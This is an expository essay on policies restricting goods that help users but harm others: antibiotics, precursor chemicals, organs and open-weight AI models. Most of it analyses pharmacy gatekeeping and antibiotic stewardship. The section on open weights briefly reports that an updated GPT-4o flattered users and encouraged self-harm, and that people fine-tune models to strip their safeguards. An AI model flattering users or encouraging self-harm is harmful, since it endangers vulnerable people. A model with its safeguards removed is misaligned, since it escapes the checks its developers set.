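# Restricting cheap, widely available goods that benefit the user and harm others: antibiotics, precursor chemicals, organs and AI models

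## How private benefit and shared harm come apart

Some goods are cheap, easy to get and useful to the person who gets them, but their use can harm other people. Antibiotics are the usual example, because a course of tablets can cure one patient's infection and also leave behind resistant bacteria that later infect somebody else. Farms, laboratories and households need certain everyday chemicals that people also use to make illicit drugs or home-made explosives. Governments have tried to restrict both goods, chiefly by requiring prescriptions for antibiotics and by limiting and recording purchases of the chemicals. Almost all governments also forbid payment for human organs. AI developers now face a related problem, because a powerful model that anyone can download, or that a customer can retrain, helps many people with ordinary work and may help a few to do serious damage.

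Economists call shared harm a negative externality, meaning a cost that falls on outsiders. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, uses pollution as an example. A factory owner weighs the factory's own costs and profits but ignores the losses of a householder near the smokestack. The owner's private cost is lower than the social cost, which includes those losses, so the factory produces more than it would if the owner had to pay for them. Externalities can also be positive. A flu vaccine protects the person who gets it and, as *How externalities impact an evaluation of strategies to prevent antimicrobial resistance* points out, makes that person less likely to infect others.

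Helbling describes two classic remedies. Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax polluters by the amount of the harm they do to others. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the parties could sometimes bargain with each other instead, provided that property rights are clear, transaction costs are low and both sides know the facts. Bargaining would help little here, because a patient with a sore throat cannot negotiate with a stranger who will catch a resistant infection six years later. How well a tax would work depends on how the harm arises.

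### Many users, each doing a little damage

Suppose that 1,000 people can each gain 10 units of benefit from using a good, and that each use causes 15 units of harm, spread evenly over the same 1,000 people. Each user bears only 15 ÷ 1,000 = 0.015 units of the harm from their own use, so using the good leaves them 9.985 units better off than abstaining. If everyone uses it for this reason, the total benefit is 10,000 and the total harm is 15,000, a net loss of 5,000, or 5 per person. This can happen without anyone being foolish or malicious. A person who abstains gives up 9.985 units to spare the other 999 people a combined 14.985. The same problem arises with only two people, because each would bear 7.5 units of the harm from their own use, which is still less than the 10 they gain.

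Antibiotic resistance roughly fits this pattern. The effectiveness of antibiotics is a common-pool resource, a stock that many people can draw on and that each user slightly depletes. *Antibiotic resistance as a tragedy of the commons* (Giubilini, 2019) compares it with the ecologist Garrett Hardin's pasture, where every herdsman gains by adding cattle until the grass is gone. *Why We Should Reexamine the "Golden Age" of Antibiotics in Social Context* (Meagher, 2024) calls the problem an "effectiveness paradox" because the drugs work less well the more people use them. It cites an estimate of over 1.27 million deaths attributable to resistant bacterial infections in 2019.

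A restriction on such a good has to reduce total use, but it does not have to identify who is to blame for the harm. Each use it prevents saves the group 5, so a rule that stops half the users recovers half the loss. Pigou's tax also works, because nobody in the example would buy at a charge of 15. Giubilini proposes a tax on antibiotics, but only when otherwise healthy people take them for minor infections that clear up by themselves.

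Real patients do not all gain 10, of course. A person with bacterial pneumonia may owe their life to an antibiotic, and a person with a cold gets nothing from it. Jia and Ma (2026), in *Antibiotic resistance, drug prices, and entry*, build that difference into a model with two periods. They rank people by how much they benefit from the drug, and they let each treatment in the first period raise the cost of treatment in the second. The best policy treats people in the first period up to the point where

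D(w₁) = w₂ · C′(w₁).

The left side is the benefit to the last person treated. The right side is the number of people treated later, multiplied by the extra harm that one more treatment today does to each of them. Buyers in an ordinary competitive market ignore the right side.

In a simple example, the benefit of treatment falls linearly from 1 for the neediest person to 0 for the least needy. The cost of treating each person in the second period rises linearly from 0 if nobody is treated in the first period to 0.5 if everybody is. The best plan treats two thirds of the population in each period, for a total welfare of 0.667. A competitive market treats everybody in the first period and only half in the second, which lowers total welfare to 0.625. The right target is therefore less use, but for a drug that saves lives it is still far above zero.

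It is harder to say how much less antibiotic use would be best for society. Weldon (2024), in *Analyzing antimicrobial resistance as a series of collective action problems*, notes that even prudent and appropriate use can reduce the drugs' effectiveness. Foster and Grundmann (2006), in *Do We Need to Put Society First?*, express the benefit to society as S(u) = I(u) · E(u), where u is the amount of use, I is the health benefit to individual patients, and E is the drugs' remaining effectiveness. If E drops steeply even at moderate use, the best level for society is well below the best level for patients, and some people whom the drug would help have to go without it. If E stays high until use is heavy, stopping useless prescriptions is enough. Foster and Grundmann did not know which curve was correct. Their sketch also leaves out a benefit that favors more use, since treating one patient can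 stop the infection from spreading to others.

Jamrozik and Heriot (2022), in *Ethics and antibiotic resistance*, doubt that the pasture is a good analogy for antibiotic use. A herdsman gains from every extra cow, but a healthy person gains almost nothing from extra antibiotics and risks allergic reactions, organ damage and a disturbed gut. Where sanitation and infection control keep resistant bacteria from spreading far, resistant infections mostly affect the people who took the antibiotics. In the terms of the example, the user's share of the harm is then far more than 0.015, and if it rose above 10, self-interest alone would be reason for restraint. They add that almost a third of prescriptions outside hospitals do not benefit the patient.

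The objection seems right for those prescriptions, and this helps anyone designing a restriction, because refusing a useless drug takes nothing from the patient. The objection has less force when the drug helps the patient and resistance spreads. In those cases, a restriction deprives the patient of a benefit.

### A few users, each doing great damage

In a second version of the example, 1,000 people again buy the good and each gains 10, but one of them causes a loss of 50,000 and the rest harm nobody. The group ends up 40,000 worse off. If the shop can check each buyer at a cost of 1, the checks cost 1,000 in total and pay for themselves once they prevent 2% of the loss. With 50,000 buyers, 50 of them dangerous, the checks would break even by stopping one of the 50.

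This is a low bar, and a check can clear it while leaving the group badly off:

| Rule | Result for the group |
|---|---|
| No check | −40,000 |
| Check that prevents 2% of the loss | −40,000 |
| Check that prevents 50% | −16,000 |
| Check that prevents 82% | 0 |
| Check that prevents 95% | +6,500 |
| Ban that everybody obeys | 0 |
| Ban that only honest buyers obey | about −50,000 |

These figures ignore the 10 that the dangerous buyer loses when a check or a ban stops him. A check has to prevent 82% of the loss to do as well as a perfect ban, but it is hard to imagine a bomb-maker obeying a ban. If only honest people obey it, the ban is the worst rule in the table. If the check wrongly turns away one honest buyer in ten, lost benefits rise by roughly 1,000 and the break-even point doubles to 4%.

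The second example describes a dual-use good, one with ordinary legitimate uses that can also cause serious harm. Petrol, for example, runs cars but can also be used to start fires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines dual-use science in much the same way, giving healthcare as a beneficial use and biological or chemical weapons as a harmful one. Precursor chemicals, the lawful ingredients of illicit drugs and explosives, are also dual-use.

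A restriction on such a good has to distinguish harmful buyers from harmless ones. Cutting total sales achieves little in itself, because nearly all sales are harmless. A tax works badly for the same reason. A tax of 50, the average harm per buyer, would drive away every honest buyer, since each gains only 10, but the one person planning an attack might well pay it.

Somebody therefore has to distinguish harmful uses from acceptable ones. This is usually a gatekeeper, a third party whose cooperation the user needs and who can refuse it, such as a barman who won't serve a drunk customer. In *Gatekeepers*, the standard treatment of the idea, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) examined when the law should hold private parties liable for cooperating if their refusal could have disrupted somebody else's misconduct. An accountant, for example, might disrupt a client's fraud by refusing to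 work for them.

Gatekeepers have their own interests. *Reluctant Guardians* (2015) observes that accountants, lawyers and bankers are mainly in business to provide services for a fee, and that detecting misconduct is not specifically their job. They lose business when they refuse a client. Doctors face a similar problem. Jamrozik and Heriot report that prescribers worry about being censured for treating too little, and that some earn money from the antibiotics they prescribe.

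A gatekeeper also needs a chokepoint, a step in supply that few actors control and that users cannot easily avoid. A strict barman on a street with twenty other bars is a gatekeeper without a chokepoint, because most of the customers he refuses will go to another bar.

### Harm to sellers and to a system of giving

Human organs are neither cheap nor easy to use. A kidney transplant requires a compatible organ, surgery on both the donor and the patient, a skilled surgical team, and anti-rejection drugs for as long as the new kidney lasts.

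Someone who sells a kidney agrees to the operation and takes the money, so any harm to the seller is only loosely an externality, which is a cost to a person who did not choose it. Defenders of a ban reply that poverty and poor information make that choice weak evidence that the sale is in the seller's interests. They also argue that allowing payment can reduce the number of organs that other people donate for free. Both claims are open to dispute, and the second is largely an empirical question.

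Restricting antibiotics would be a great success if it halved the number of courses taken for colds, but a ban on paying for organs has to stop the payments without reducing the number of transplants. Losing half of all transplants would be a disaster, even if all of the lost ones had been paid for, unless unpaid donation replaced them.

Organs are still worth comparing with the cheap goods because they are an extreme case. A transplant requires surgeons and a hospital, and often involves an insurer, so the law can control the trade about as tightly as any, but the buyers are also about as desperate as any. If people evade payment bans even under those conditions, they will probably evade restrictions on less tightly controlled goods more often. If the bans do work, the need for a hospital is probably much of the reason, so similar bans may not work for goods that can be used without one.

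### Open weights and fine-tuning

The model behind a chatbot consists largely of weights, numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Bengio and colleagues call a model "open-weight" when anyone can download its weights. The developer of such a model can no longer see who is using it or change what they do with it, much as a restaurant that publishes its recipes can't see who is cooking or change what they cook. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, stress that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back.

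*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own computers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

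Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen data. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its old letters so that it drafts new ones in the house style. The same technique can remove a model's safeguards, which are meant to stop it from giving harmful help. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned for this purpose. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can do this privately. A customer who lacks either can upload data to a fine-tuning service, a company that runs the training on its own machines and can therefore refuse the job.

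Misuse of AI models mostly resembles the second example, with many harmless users and a few dangerous ones. But Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on innocent data can accidentally weaken safeguards, so careless users matter as well as malicious ones. Models are also harder to restrict than chemicals because they can be copied. Stopping half the purchases of a chemical keeps half of it off the market, but one person who downloads a model can pass it to everybody else, so stopping half the downloads may achieve nothing.

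### What "partly worked" means

A restriction partly worked if there was a measured fall in use or harm after subtracting whatever people switched to. Suppose a new rule cuts pharmacy sales of one antibiotic by 30 packs in every 100, and sales of a rival antibiotic rise by 20 packs. The net fall is 10 packs. Any extra packs bought from street sellers reduce it further, but pharmacy records don't include them. These shifts are called displacement, and people can switch to another seller, route or country as easily as to another product.

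A closely related idea in AI policy is marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Both ideas help analysts avoid crediting a restriction or blaming a release for something that would have happened anyway.

Use and harm also need to be measured separately. In the first example, 10% less use means 10% less harm. In the second, sales may fall by half without reducing harm at all, because the one dangerous buyer still gets the product. Lower sales of a precursor are therefore weak evidence of reduced harm by themselves, and figures on drug supply or bombings are better evidence. For organs, the number of paid transplants means little without the total number of transplants.

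The total harm a rule prevents depends on how long it lasts as well as how much it cuts harm each year. A rule that cuts harm by 20% for one year prevents less than one that cuts it by 5% for ten years. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight AI models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months, so one developer's decision to keep a model closed may delay open access to similar capabilities by less than a year, unless other developers do the same.

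## Prescription-only antibiotics and the pharmacist as gatekeeper

Under a prescription rule, a doctor decides whether a patient needs an antibiotic, and a pharmacist refuses to sell it without the doctor's prescription. In many countries the rule went unenforced for years, and pharmacies sold antibiotics to anyone who asked. Several Latin American governments began enforcing their rules between 1999 and 2010, and researchers used commercial sales records to measure the results.

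### Kraakman's conditions

Kraakman did not think that everyone who could block misconduct should have a legal duty to do so. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the four conditions that he set. In plainer words, they are:

- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers do not deter it.
- Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are missing or too weak.
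- The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever other sellers the market offers.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs that gatekeeping imposes on innocent people.

Antibiotics need a gatekeeper on these terms. No government could fine millions of people for treating their own colds, and nobody can trace a resistant infection back to the tablets that contributed to it. A pharmacy earns money on each sale, so it has little commercial reason to refuse one. But "misconduct" is an awkward word for what patients do, since many of them believe the drug will cure a cold.

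Pharmacists can also detect violations easily. Zittrain describes Kraakman's distinction between bouncers, who turn people away on a simple test, and chaperones, who know their clients well enough to monitor and influence them. A pharmacist enforcing a prescription rule is a bouncer, who only has to check whether the customer has a prescription. Even an untrained assistant can do that, which matters because assistants often run the counter. *Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices Regarding Antibiotic Sales in Pharmacies in Medellín, Colombia* (Montes Colonia, Ramírez Patiño and Higuita-Gutiérrez, 2023) found assistants serving in 48.4% of 277 pharmacies. The doctor, who is closer to a chaperone, makes the harder judgment of whether a cough is bacterial.

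The main weakness of using pharmacists as gatekeepers is that they may be unreliable. Tuch (2017) notes in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* that gatekeepers who face liability may put more effort into escaping it than into preventing wrongdoing. Customers can usually go to another pharmacy, so pharmacies can block access only if nearly all of them refuse to sell antibiotics without a prescription, which depends on how the government enforces the rule.

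### Chile, Colombia, Venezuela and Mexico before 2010

Wirtz, Herrera-Patino and colleagues (2013), in *Analysing policy interventions to prohibit over-the-counter antibiotic sales*, compared four countries that took different approaches to prohibiting these sales. They measured private-sector sales in defined daily doses, the World Health Organization's standard unit, per 1,000 inhabitants per day. A figure of 10 means pharmacies sold enough for 10 people in every 1,000 to take a standard dose each day.

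| Country | What the government did | Immediate change in daily doses per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Chile, from 1999 | Enforced the rule nationwide, with a wider package of measures | −5.56 |
| Colombia, from 2005 | Reformed sales in the capital district only | −1.00 |
| Venezuela, from 2006 | Restricted some antibiotics only, with no awareness campaign | No significant change |
| Mexico, before 2010 | Had a law but did not enforce it | No significant change |

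*Assessing the impact of law enforcement to reduce over-the-counter (OTC) sales* (Jacobs, Robertson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 15 studies from ten countries and gives more detail on each reform. Chilean pharmacies had to keep the prescriptions they filled, and inspectors checked them. The government ran a media campaign and involved pharmacists in designing the scheme. It also removed antibiotics from the list of medicines that earned pharmacy staff sales incentives, so staff no longer lost a bonus by refusing a sale. Antibiotic use fell by about 38% from 14.5 daily doses before the reform.

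Colombia's drop was about 12% from a starting level of 8. Officials in Bogotá told the public about the change, but Jacobs and colleagues found no information on inspections or on whether pharmacies had to keep prescriptions. Venezuela required prescriptions for four groups of antibiotics, but not for penicillins. Penicillin sales then rose sharply, and total use went from 9.99 daily doses in early 2003 to 15.38 in late 2008. The rule did not cause all of that rise, because some of it came earlier, but customers without a prescription could still buy an unrestricted antibiotic instead.

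The ranking is consistent with the idea that thorough enforcement works better, but we cannot tell from four countries which of Chile's measures were effective, because Chile combined the inspections, the campaign, the pharmacists' involvement and the end of sales bonuses. Wirtz and colleagues also warn that the share of the population covered by the sales data changed over time, which can look like a change in use.

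Chile's gain did not fully last. Use rose from 7.57 daily doses in 2003 to 9.91 in 2008. That was still below the 12.3 that Jacobs and colleagues report for early 1997, so part of the reduction seems to have lasted nine years, although they describe the 2008 level as similar to the level before the reform. Santa-Ana-Tellez, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Over-the-Counter Restrictions on Antibiotic Consumption in Brazil and Mexico*, suggest that use rose again because Chile did not keep up the public education and the work with pharmacists. A smaller gain also faded in North Macedonia, where the share of children whose antibiotics came with a prescription rose from 89% to 95% after a media campaign in 2015. A year later the improvement had gone, even though the government had by then introduced fines for pharmacies.

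### The 2010 enforcement in Mexico and Brazil

Mexico and Brazil both started enforcing their rules in 2010. The Mexican government argued that people who treated themselves with antibiotics during the 2009 influenza epidemic had delayed the diagnosis of life-threatening complications. In Brazil, hospital deaths from a multi-resistant strain of *Klebsiella* bacteria sped up the decision. From 25 August, Mexican pharmacy owners had to keep and register prescriptions or face fines. Brazil's ban on sales without a prescription took effect on 29 November. Neither government ran a campaign against misuse, though Mexico's did tell the public about the new rules.

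Santa-Ana-Tellez and colleagues obtained quarterly retail sales of antibiotics from January 2007 to June 2012. Over that period, use rose from 5.7 to 8.5 daily doses per 1,000 people in Brazil and fell from 10.5 to 7.5 in Mexico. Use was already rising in Brazil and falling in Mexico before either government acted, so these changes alone don't show that the rule failed in Brazil and succeeded in Mexico. The end points also exaggerate the contrast, because people take more antibiotics in winter. Brazil's figures start in a summer quarter and end in a winter one, while Mexico's start in winter and end after it.

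The researchers therefore used an interrupted time series, a design that compares the level and trend of a measure before and after a policy starts. In its basic form, the model is

Yₜ = a + b·t + c·Pₜ + d·(t − T)·Pₜ.

Y is antibiotic use in quarter t, and P is 0 before the rule starts at time T and 1 afterwards. The starting level is a, and the trend before the rule is b. The effect of the rule appears in c, the sudden jump or drop at T, and in d, the change in the trend afterwards. Two countries can have opposite prior trends (b) and the same sudden change (c).

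Antibiotic sales might also have shifted in late 2010 for an unrelated reason, such as an economic boom. To allow for this, the researchers compared them with sales of blood-pressure drugs, which the new rules did not cover but a change in the wider market would affect. They also adjusted for the seasons and left out the quarter in which each rule began.

The drop, c, was 1.35 daily doses in Brazil and 1.17 in Mexico, roughly an eighth of previous use in each country. The change in trend, d, was close to zero in both. Because use dropped once and then roughly followed its earlier trend, the researchers could find a similar effect in both countries even though total use rose in Brazil and fell in Mexico. Brazilian use grew by an average of 0.18 daily doses a quarter over the whole period, enough to make up the drop in under two years. Brazil could therefore use more antibiotics in 2012 than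 in 2007 but still fewer than it would have without the rule. In Mexico, where use was already falling, the drop equalled about two years of that decline.

Sales of penicillins fell in both countries, by 0.64 daily doses in Brazil and 0.86 in Mexico. Sales of quinolones, a class that includes ciprofloxacin, did not change significantly in either. Mexicans who treated themselves mostly took penicillins, so we would expect this pattern if the rule mainly stopped self-medication.

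The exact figures are uncertain. The drop in Mexico was statistically significant only after adjusting for the seasons. The data also include only six full quarters after the rule in Brazil and seven in Mexico, too few to say much about the later trend. Santa Ana Tellez (2016) acknowledges in *Evaluating pharmaceutical policies using cross-national comparisons and time series analysis* that the comparison with blood-pressure drugs has a flaw in Brazil, where a government programme called Farmácia Popular subsidised medicines for chronic diseases differently from other drugs. If the subsidies pushed up sales of blood-pressure drugs just as the antibiotic rule began, the comparison would overstate the drop in antibiotics.

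*The Impact of Restricting Over-the-Counter Sales of Antimicrobial Drugs*, a separate Brazilian evaluation, makes it unlikely that the drop was an artefact. It reports that sales fell abruptly in private pharmacies, with no effect in the public health system, where patients had always needed a prescription. The public system is a good comparison because it had the same bacteria and winters but no change in the rule. *Strategies to Improve Antimicrobial Utilization with a Special Focus on Developing Countries* puts the fall at 1.87 daily doses, with larger falls in the more developed regions and in state capitals. The Brazilian evaluation also found that sales grew more slowly after the rule than before, whereas Santa-Ana-Tellez and colleagues found no change in the trend. The evaluation used monthly data, which gave it three times as many data points, but Jacobs and colleagues could not identify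 the cause of the disagreement.

The effect in Mexico may have faded. Santa Ana Tellez repeated the analysis with data up to early 2013, mainly to see whether people had switched to painkillers and cold medicines, which they partly had. The estimated drop in antibiotic use was about 1.5 daily doses in both countries. In Mexico, however, the trend was 0.11 daily doses a quarter higher after the rule than before it. If that continued, use would return to its old path after about three and a half years. This is an extrapolation from a short series, but it resembles what happened in Chile.

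Lower use did not produce a visible fall in resistance either. One study in the review by Jacobs and colleagues followed *E. coli* from urine samples at a Brazilian teaching hospital from 2009 to 2015. Resistance to most classes of antibiotics kept rising even though sales in the same metropolitan area had dropped. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single hospital, and resistance might have risen faster without the rule. But while these reforms measurably reduced sales, nobody has shown how much shared harm they prevented.

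### Winter penicillin and the dispute over Brazil

Because total sales do not show whether the rule stopped useless courses or useful ones, Santa Ana Tellez and colleagues looked at how penicillin use varied by season. Colds and flu peak in the colder months, and antibiotics do not work against the viruses that cause them, so a large winter rise in penicillin use suggests that people are taking it for illnesses it cannot treat. Earlier research found a gap between winter and summer use of about 23% in northern European countries, where misuse is low, and 38% in southern Europe, where it is high. Before the rules, the gap was 46% in Mexico and 39% in Brazil.

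In Mexico the gap then shrank from 1.1 to 0.7 daily doses, or by 36%. (The thesis also gives the cut as 63%, which does not match its figures.) The winter rise in ampicillin, which doctors no longer widely recommend for respiratory infections because several of the bacteria resist it, fell by 93%. The winter rise in amoxicillin with clavulanic acid, which guidelines do recommend for bacterial cases, did not change significantly. So the lost sales seem to have been largely those that helped patients least. The measure is indirect, since some bacterial infections also become more common in winter, but that would not explain why sales of the two drugs changed so differently.

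Brazil's winter gap did not change significantly. Lopes-Júnior and colleagues objected to this result in a published letter, "Decrease in Penicillin Sales in Brazil after Over-The-Counter Restrictions". They had compared annual sales in about 3,000 pharmacies before and after the rule and found falls of 20% for penicillins, 25% for macrolides and 30% for tetracyclines. Santa Ana Tellez and colleagues replied that they too had reported an immediate fall, of 15% for penicillins. They attributed the differences to the data and the method, because comparing averages ignores the existing trend.

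The reply is right that the two results are compatible. Penicillin sales can fall by a similar amount in summer and winter, which lowers the total and leaves the gap unchanged. Its point about method is weaker, because ignoring the trend cannot explain why the critics found a larger fall. When sales are growing, comparing one year with the next makes a restriction look less effective than it was. The different sample of pharmacies is a more likely reason. Neither side's figures show that Brazilians stopped buying penicillin for colds. Brazil's enforcement was probably looser at first. Santa-Ana-Tellez and colleagues mention anecdotal reports that pharmacies were not keeping prescriptions properly, and in April 2013 the government made pharmacies report antibiotic sales through its electronic system for controlled drugs.

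### What pharmacists do when a customer asks

Sales records cannot show what happens at the counter, and asking pharmacists is unreliable, so researchers send simulated patients, trained people who describe an invented illness and record what the pharmacist offers. Kunow and Langer (2025), in *Simulated patient methodology for the investigation of community pharmacy practice*, found that researchers had used the method in pharmacies in at least 52 countries. In an experiment in Vietnam in the late 1990s, one group of pharmacies received inspections, training and peer pressure. Afterwards, only 20% of the pharmacists in that group said they would sell the antibiotic cefalexin without a prescription, but 56% of the same pharmacies sold it to a simulated patient.

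Even so, that was a real improvement, because 95% of the treated pharmacies had sold the drug before the programme. In a comparison group, the figure fell only from 94% to 89%. The same programme had no measurable effect in pharmacies in Thailand. A later Thai project targeted village grocery shops, which also sold antibiotics. Community leaders and officials visited the owners in person, and the share of shops stocking antibiotics fell from 79% to 23%.

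The most recent studies show that pharmacists still often fail as gatekeepers. Khan, Fareed and colleagues (2026), in *Non-prescription antibiotics dispensing for common infections using simulated patients*, sent pharmacy students to 173 drugstores in Bahawalpur, Pakistan, in May and June 2025. The students described flu, diarrhoea, a sore throat or a urinary infection, and 167 of the drugstores (96.5%) offered an antibiotic without a prescription. Four in five of those offered one before the student mentioned antibiotics. Only nine of the drugstores had a qualified person on duty. In Ho Chi Minh City, Do, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Antibiotic dispensing without a prescription across community pharmacies*, found that 83.0% of 352 pharmacies supplied antibiotics for a common cold in the first half of 2023. *Antibiotic dispensing practices and patterns of non-prescription antibiotic sales*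 (2026) reports that 54.4% of 158 dispensers in Ghana said they supplied antibiotics without a prescription, but the Vietnamese experiment suggests that the true figure is higher than these self-reports.

China is the clearest case of pharmacies ignoring a strict law. For *Sales of antibiotics without a prescription in pharmacies, 2017 and 2021, China* (2023), Chen, Xie and colleagues sent medical students with mild cold symptoms to more than 1,000 pharmacies in each year. Between the surveys, the government raised the fine for selling antibiotics without a prescription from about $140 to $4,215. The share of pharmacies that did so fell only from 83.6% to 78.3%, and about half of that fall came from places that had temporarily banned such sales because of COVID-19. By 2021, 97% of pharmacies displayed a sign saying that antibiotics required a prescription, but only 13% asked the student for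 one.

The thirtyfold increase in the fine presumably had so little effect because pharmacists did not expect to pay it. If inspectors catch one illegal sale in 100,000, a fine of $4,215 costs the pharmacist an average of about four cents per sale. If they catch one in 1,000, it costs more than four dollars, which could easily exceed the profit on a box of amoxicillin. Whether the law can induce the gatekeeper to act, as Kraakman's condition requires, therefore depends as much on inspectors as on the law itself.

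Pharmacists in some places do refuse to supply antibiotics without a prescription. *Factors associated with inappropriate antibiotic use in South African communities*, a 2026 survey, reports that 22.8% of respondents had obtained antibiotics without one. It cites simulated-patient studies in which South African pharmacists mostly refused antibiotics for coughs and colds but supplied them much more readily for suspected sexually transmitted infections. A study that used only colds would therefore overstate how reliably pharmacists refuse. The survey also identifies tablets left over from earlier prescriptions as a source, which pharmacists don't control.

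### Who gains from the sale

Santa-Ana-Tellez and colleagues estimate that 40% of retail antibiotic sales in Mexico were made without a prescription before enforcement. *Country data on AMR in Mexico* gives a national figure of 18%, while *Prevalence of Antibiotics Prescription and Assessment of Prescribed Daily Dose in Outpatients* gives 65% for one city on the United States border. These estimates vary too widely to show how much money pharmacies stood to lose, but the pharmacies' response suggests that it was considerable.

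Many Mexican pharmacies opened medical offices on the premises or next door and sent customers who wanted antibiotics there for a prescription. Market consultants had recommended this as a way to avoid losing antibiotic sales. A pharmacist who fills one of these valid prescriptions complies fully with the law. Santa-Ana-Tellez and colleagues had no data on what these doctors prescribed, but thought the new prescriptions probably replaced part of the lost sales.

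Something similar may have happened in Bosnia and Herzegovina without any such offices. In one part of the country, the share of pharmacies that sold antibiotics to a simulated patient with a urinary infection fell from 58% in 2010 to 18.5% in 2015. National sales of antibiotics fell only slightly, from 17.6 to 16.8 daily doses. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that more patients went to a doctor and got a prescription. If so, pharmacists enforced the prescription rule without much reducing antibiotic use. Some of those patients will have benefited from a better diagnosis or a better choice of drug, but that does little to slow resistance.

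The effect of a prescription rule therefore depends heavily on the doctor, whose incentives are also poor. *Pharmaceutical Gatekeepers* (Darrow, 2014) applies Kraakman's framework to doctors in the United States and explains why they prescribe drugs of little value. The doctor does not pay for the drug. The patient may have asked for it, and explaining why it will not help takes longer than writing the prescription. The paper covers ineffective medicines in general, but its description fits an antibiotic for a cold well, even when the doctor has no financial stake in the sale.

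A government can at least remove the financial stake. South Korea did so in 2000, when it separated prescribing from dispensing. Until then, doctors had sold medicines to their own patients, and pharmacists had supplied antibiotics on their own judgment. The reform required most outpatients to get the prescription from one business and the drug from another, so that neither could both recommend antibiotics and profit from selling them. The Mexican offices, by contrast, kept the doctor and the pharmacist formally separate but gave them a shared interest in the sale. A separation like South Korea's does not address the other pressures that Darrow describes, so it should reduce unnecessary prescriptions but not end them.

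### People without a doctor

The most serious objection to strict enforcement is that it could deny treatment to the innocent people in Kraakman's account. Jacobs and colleagues note that many poor and rural patients go first to a pharmacy or chemical shop for care. *Prevalence and Associated Factors for Purchasing Antibiotics Without a Prescription Among Patients*, published in 2025, describes a rural South African province where patients travel long distances to clinics, wait for hours and may find no doctor there. If the pharmacist refuses to treat a child with pneumonia, the child may get no antibiotic. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues more broadly that government prescription requirements for all medicines add cost and delay, block access to useful drugs and do more harm than good.

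One reply is that most of the lost sales would have done patients little good. The collapse of winter ampicillin sales in Mexico supports this. Another reply is that easy access can delay proper care, as the Mexican government argued after the influenza epidemic. *Country data on AMR in Brazil* accepts that people with little access to health care may need to buy antibiotics without a prescription, but it also points to the risk of misuse and growing resistance, which eventually leaves poor patients without working drugs too.

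These are good replies about the average sale, but they do not address the child with pneumonia, and a few very bad outcomes may barely change an average. The evidence does not show how many there were, because none of the 15 studies that Jacobs and colleagues reviewed reported whether people with bacterial infections went untreated after enforcement began. The studies measured sales, resistance, pharmacists' behaviour and what people knew about antibiotics. Sales could have fallen by 1.2 daily doses with many untreated infections or with none.

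The objection is strongest where the nearest doctor is far away and weak in a city with clinics on most streets. This is a reason to enforce the rule first where patients can easily see a doctor, and to provide that access elsewhere before enforcing it there. The Mexican pharmacy offices probably weakened the restriction, but they gave people a cheap and quick way to see a doctor, which a stricter rule alone would not have done. Another option is to let trained pharmacists supply a few antibiotics on their own judgment. This could save lives in a village without a doctor, but the pharmacist deciding whether a patient needs the drug would also profit from selling it, so the arrangement would need regular checks on what pharmacists supply.

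## Antibiotic stewardship: managing use after access is granted

A pharmacist's control over an antibiotic ends when the customer leaves the shop. The drug may be the wrong one, or the patient may take it a week longer than necessary, and the pharmacist will probably never find out. Stewardship is the continuing attempt to manage how people use a good after they have access to it, through guidance, review, feedback and reserved categories.

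A gatekeeper decides once whether to supply a good, while a steward keeps reviewing how it is used and can change the rules. If a hospital doctor prescribes ten days of an antibiotic and a test on the third day shows that the illness is viral, a steward can still stop the last seven days of treatment.

Hibbard, Mendelson and colleagues (2024) report in *Antimicrobial stewardship* that hospitals have run stewardship programmes since the 1970s, although the name dates from the 1990s. They found no definition that the main international health bodies had formally endorsed, so they defined stewardship as using antibiotics in a way that keeps them available to patients now and effective for patients in the future. This covers whether to use a drug and how to use it, including the dose and the length of treatment. Good stewardship can therefore mean treating some patients sooner, because early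 antibiotics save lives in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

### Inside a hospital programme

The standard American guide is *The Core Elements of Hospital Antibiotic Stewardship Programs* (2019), from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It estimates that about 30% of the antibiotics prescribed in US acute care hospitals are unnecessary or poorly chosen. A doctor and a pharmacist usually run a hospital's stewardship programme together.

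A doctor who suspects pneumonia may want to start a broad-spectrum antibiotic, one that kills many kinds of bacteria. If the drug is on the hospital's restricted list, the doctor first needs approval from the stewardship team, whose experts can refuse the request or suggest a better drug or dose. The team must answer quickly because a delay could kill a patient with sepsis, and the CDC advises programmes to watch for such delays.

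As laboratory results arrive over the next few days, a member of the stewardship team who is not treating the patient compares them with the prescription and the hospital's guidelines. The reviewer may suggest stopping the antibiotic, switching to one that kills fewer kinds of bacteria, or shortening the course. Many hospitals also ask the treating doctors to reassess their own prescriptions, but this seems to be a weaker check. In one trial, such reassessments after two or three days improved the choice of drug but did not reduce total antibiotic use.

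The reviewer then gives the advice to the prescriber, preferably in person. The programme also compares whole wards by dividing the amount of antibiotics each ward used by the amount a statistical model predicts for similar wards. A ward that gave 600 patient-days of treatment when the model predicted 500 scores 1.2. The team can use high scores to choose which wards to investigate, though a high score doesn't prove misuse.

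The hospital's laboratory combines its test results into a report on which antibiotics still work against the bacteria found there. If the usual drug for urinary infections has begun to fail, the stewardship team can revise its guideline to recommend a different one, and reviewers then check new prescriptions against it. A prescription rule at a pharmacy counter isn't updated this way, because the pharmacist never learns whether the treatment worked.

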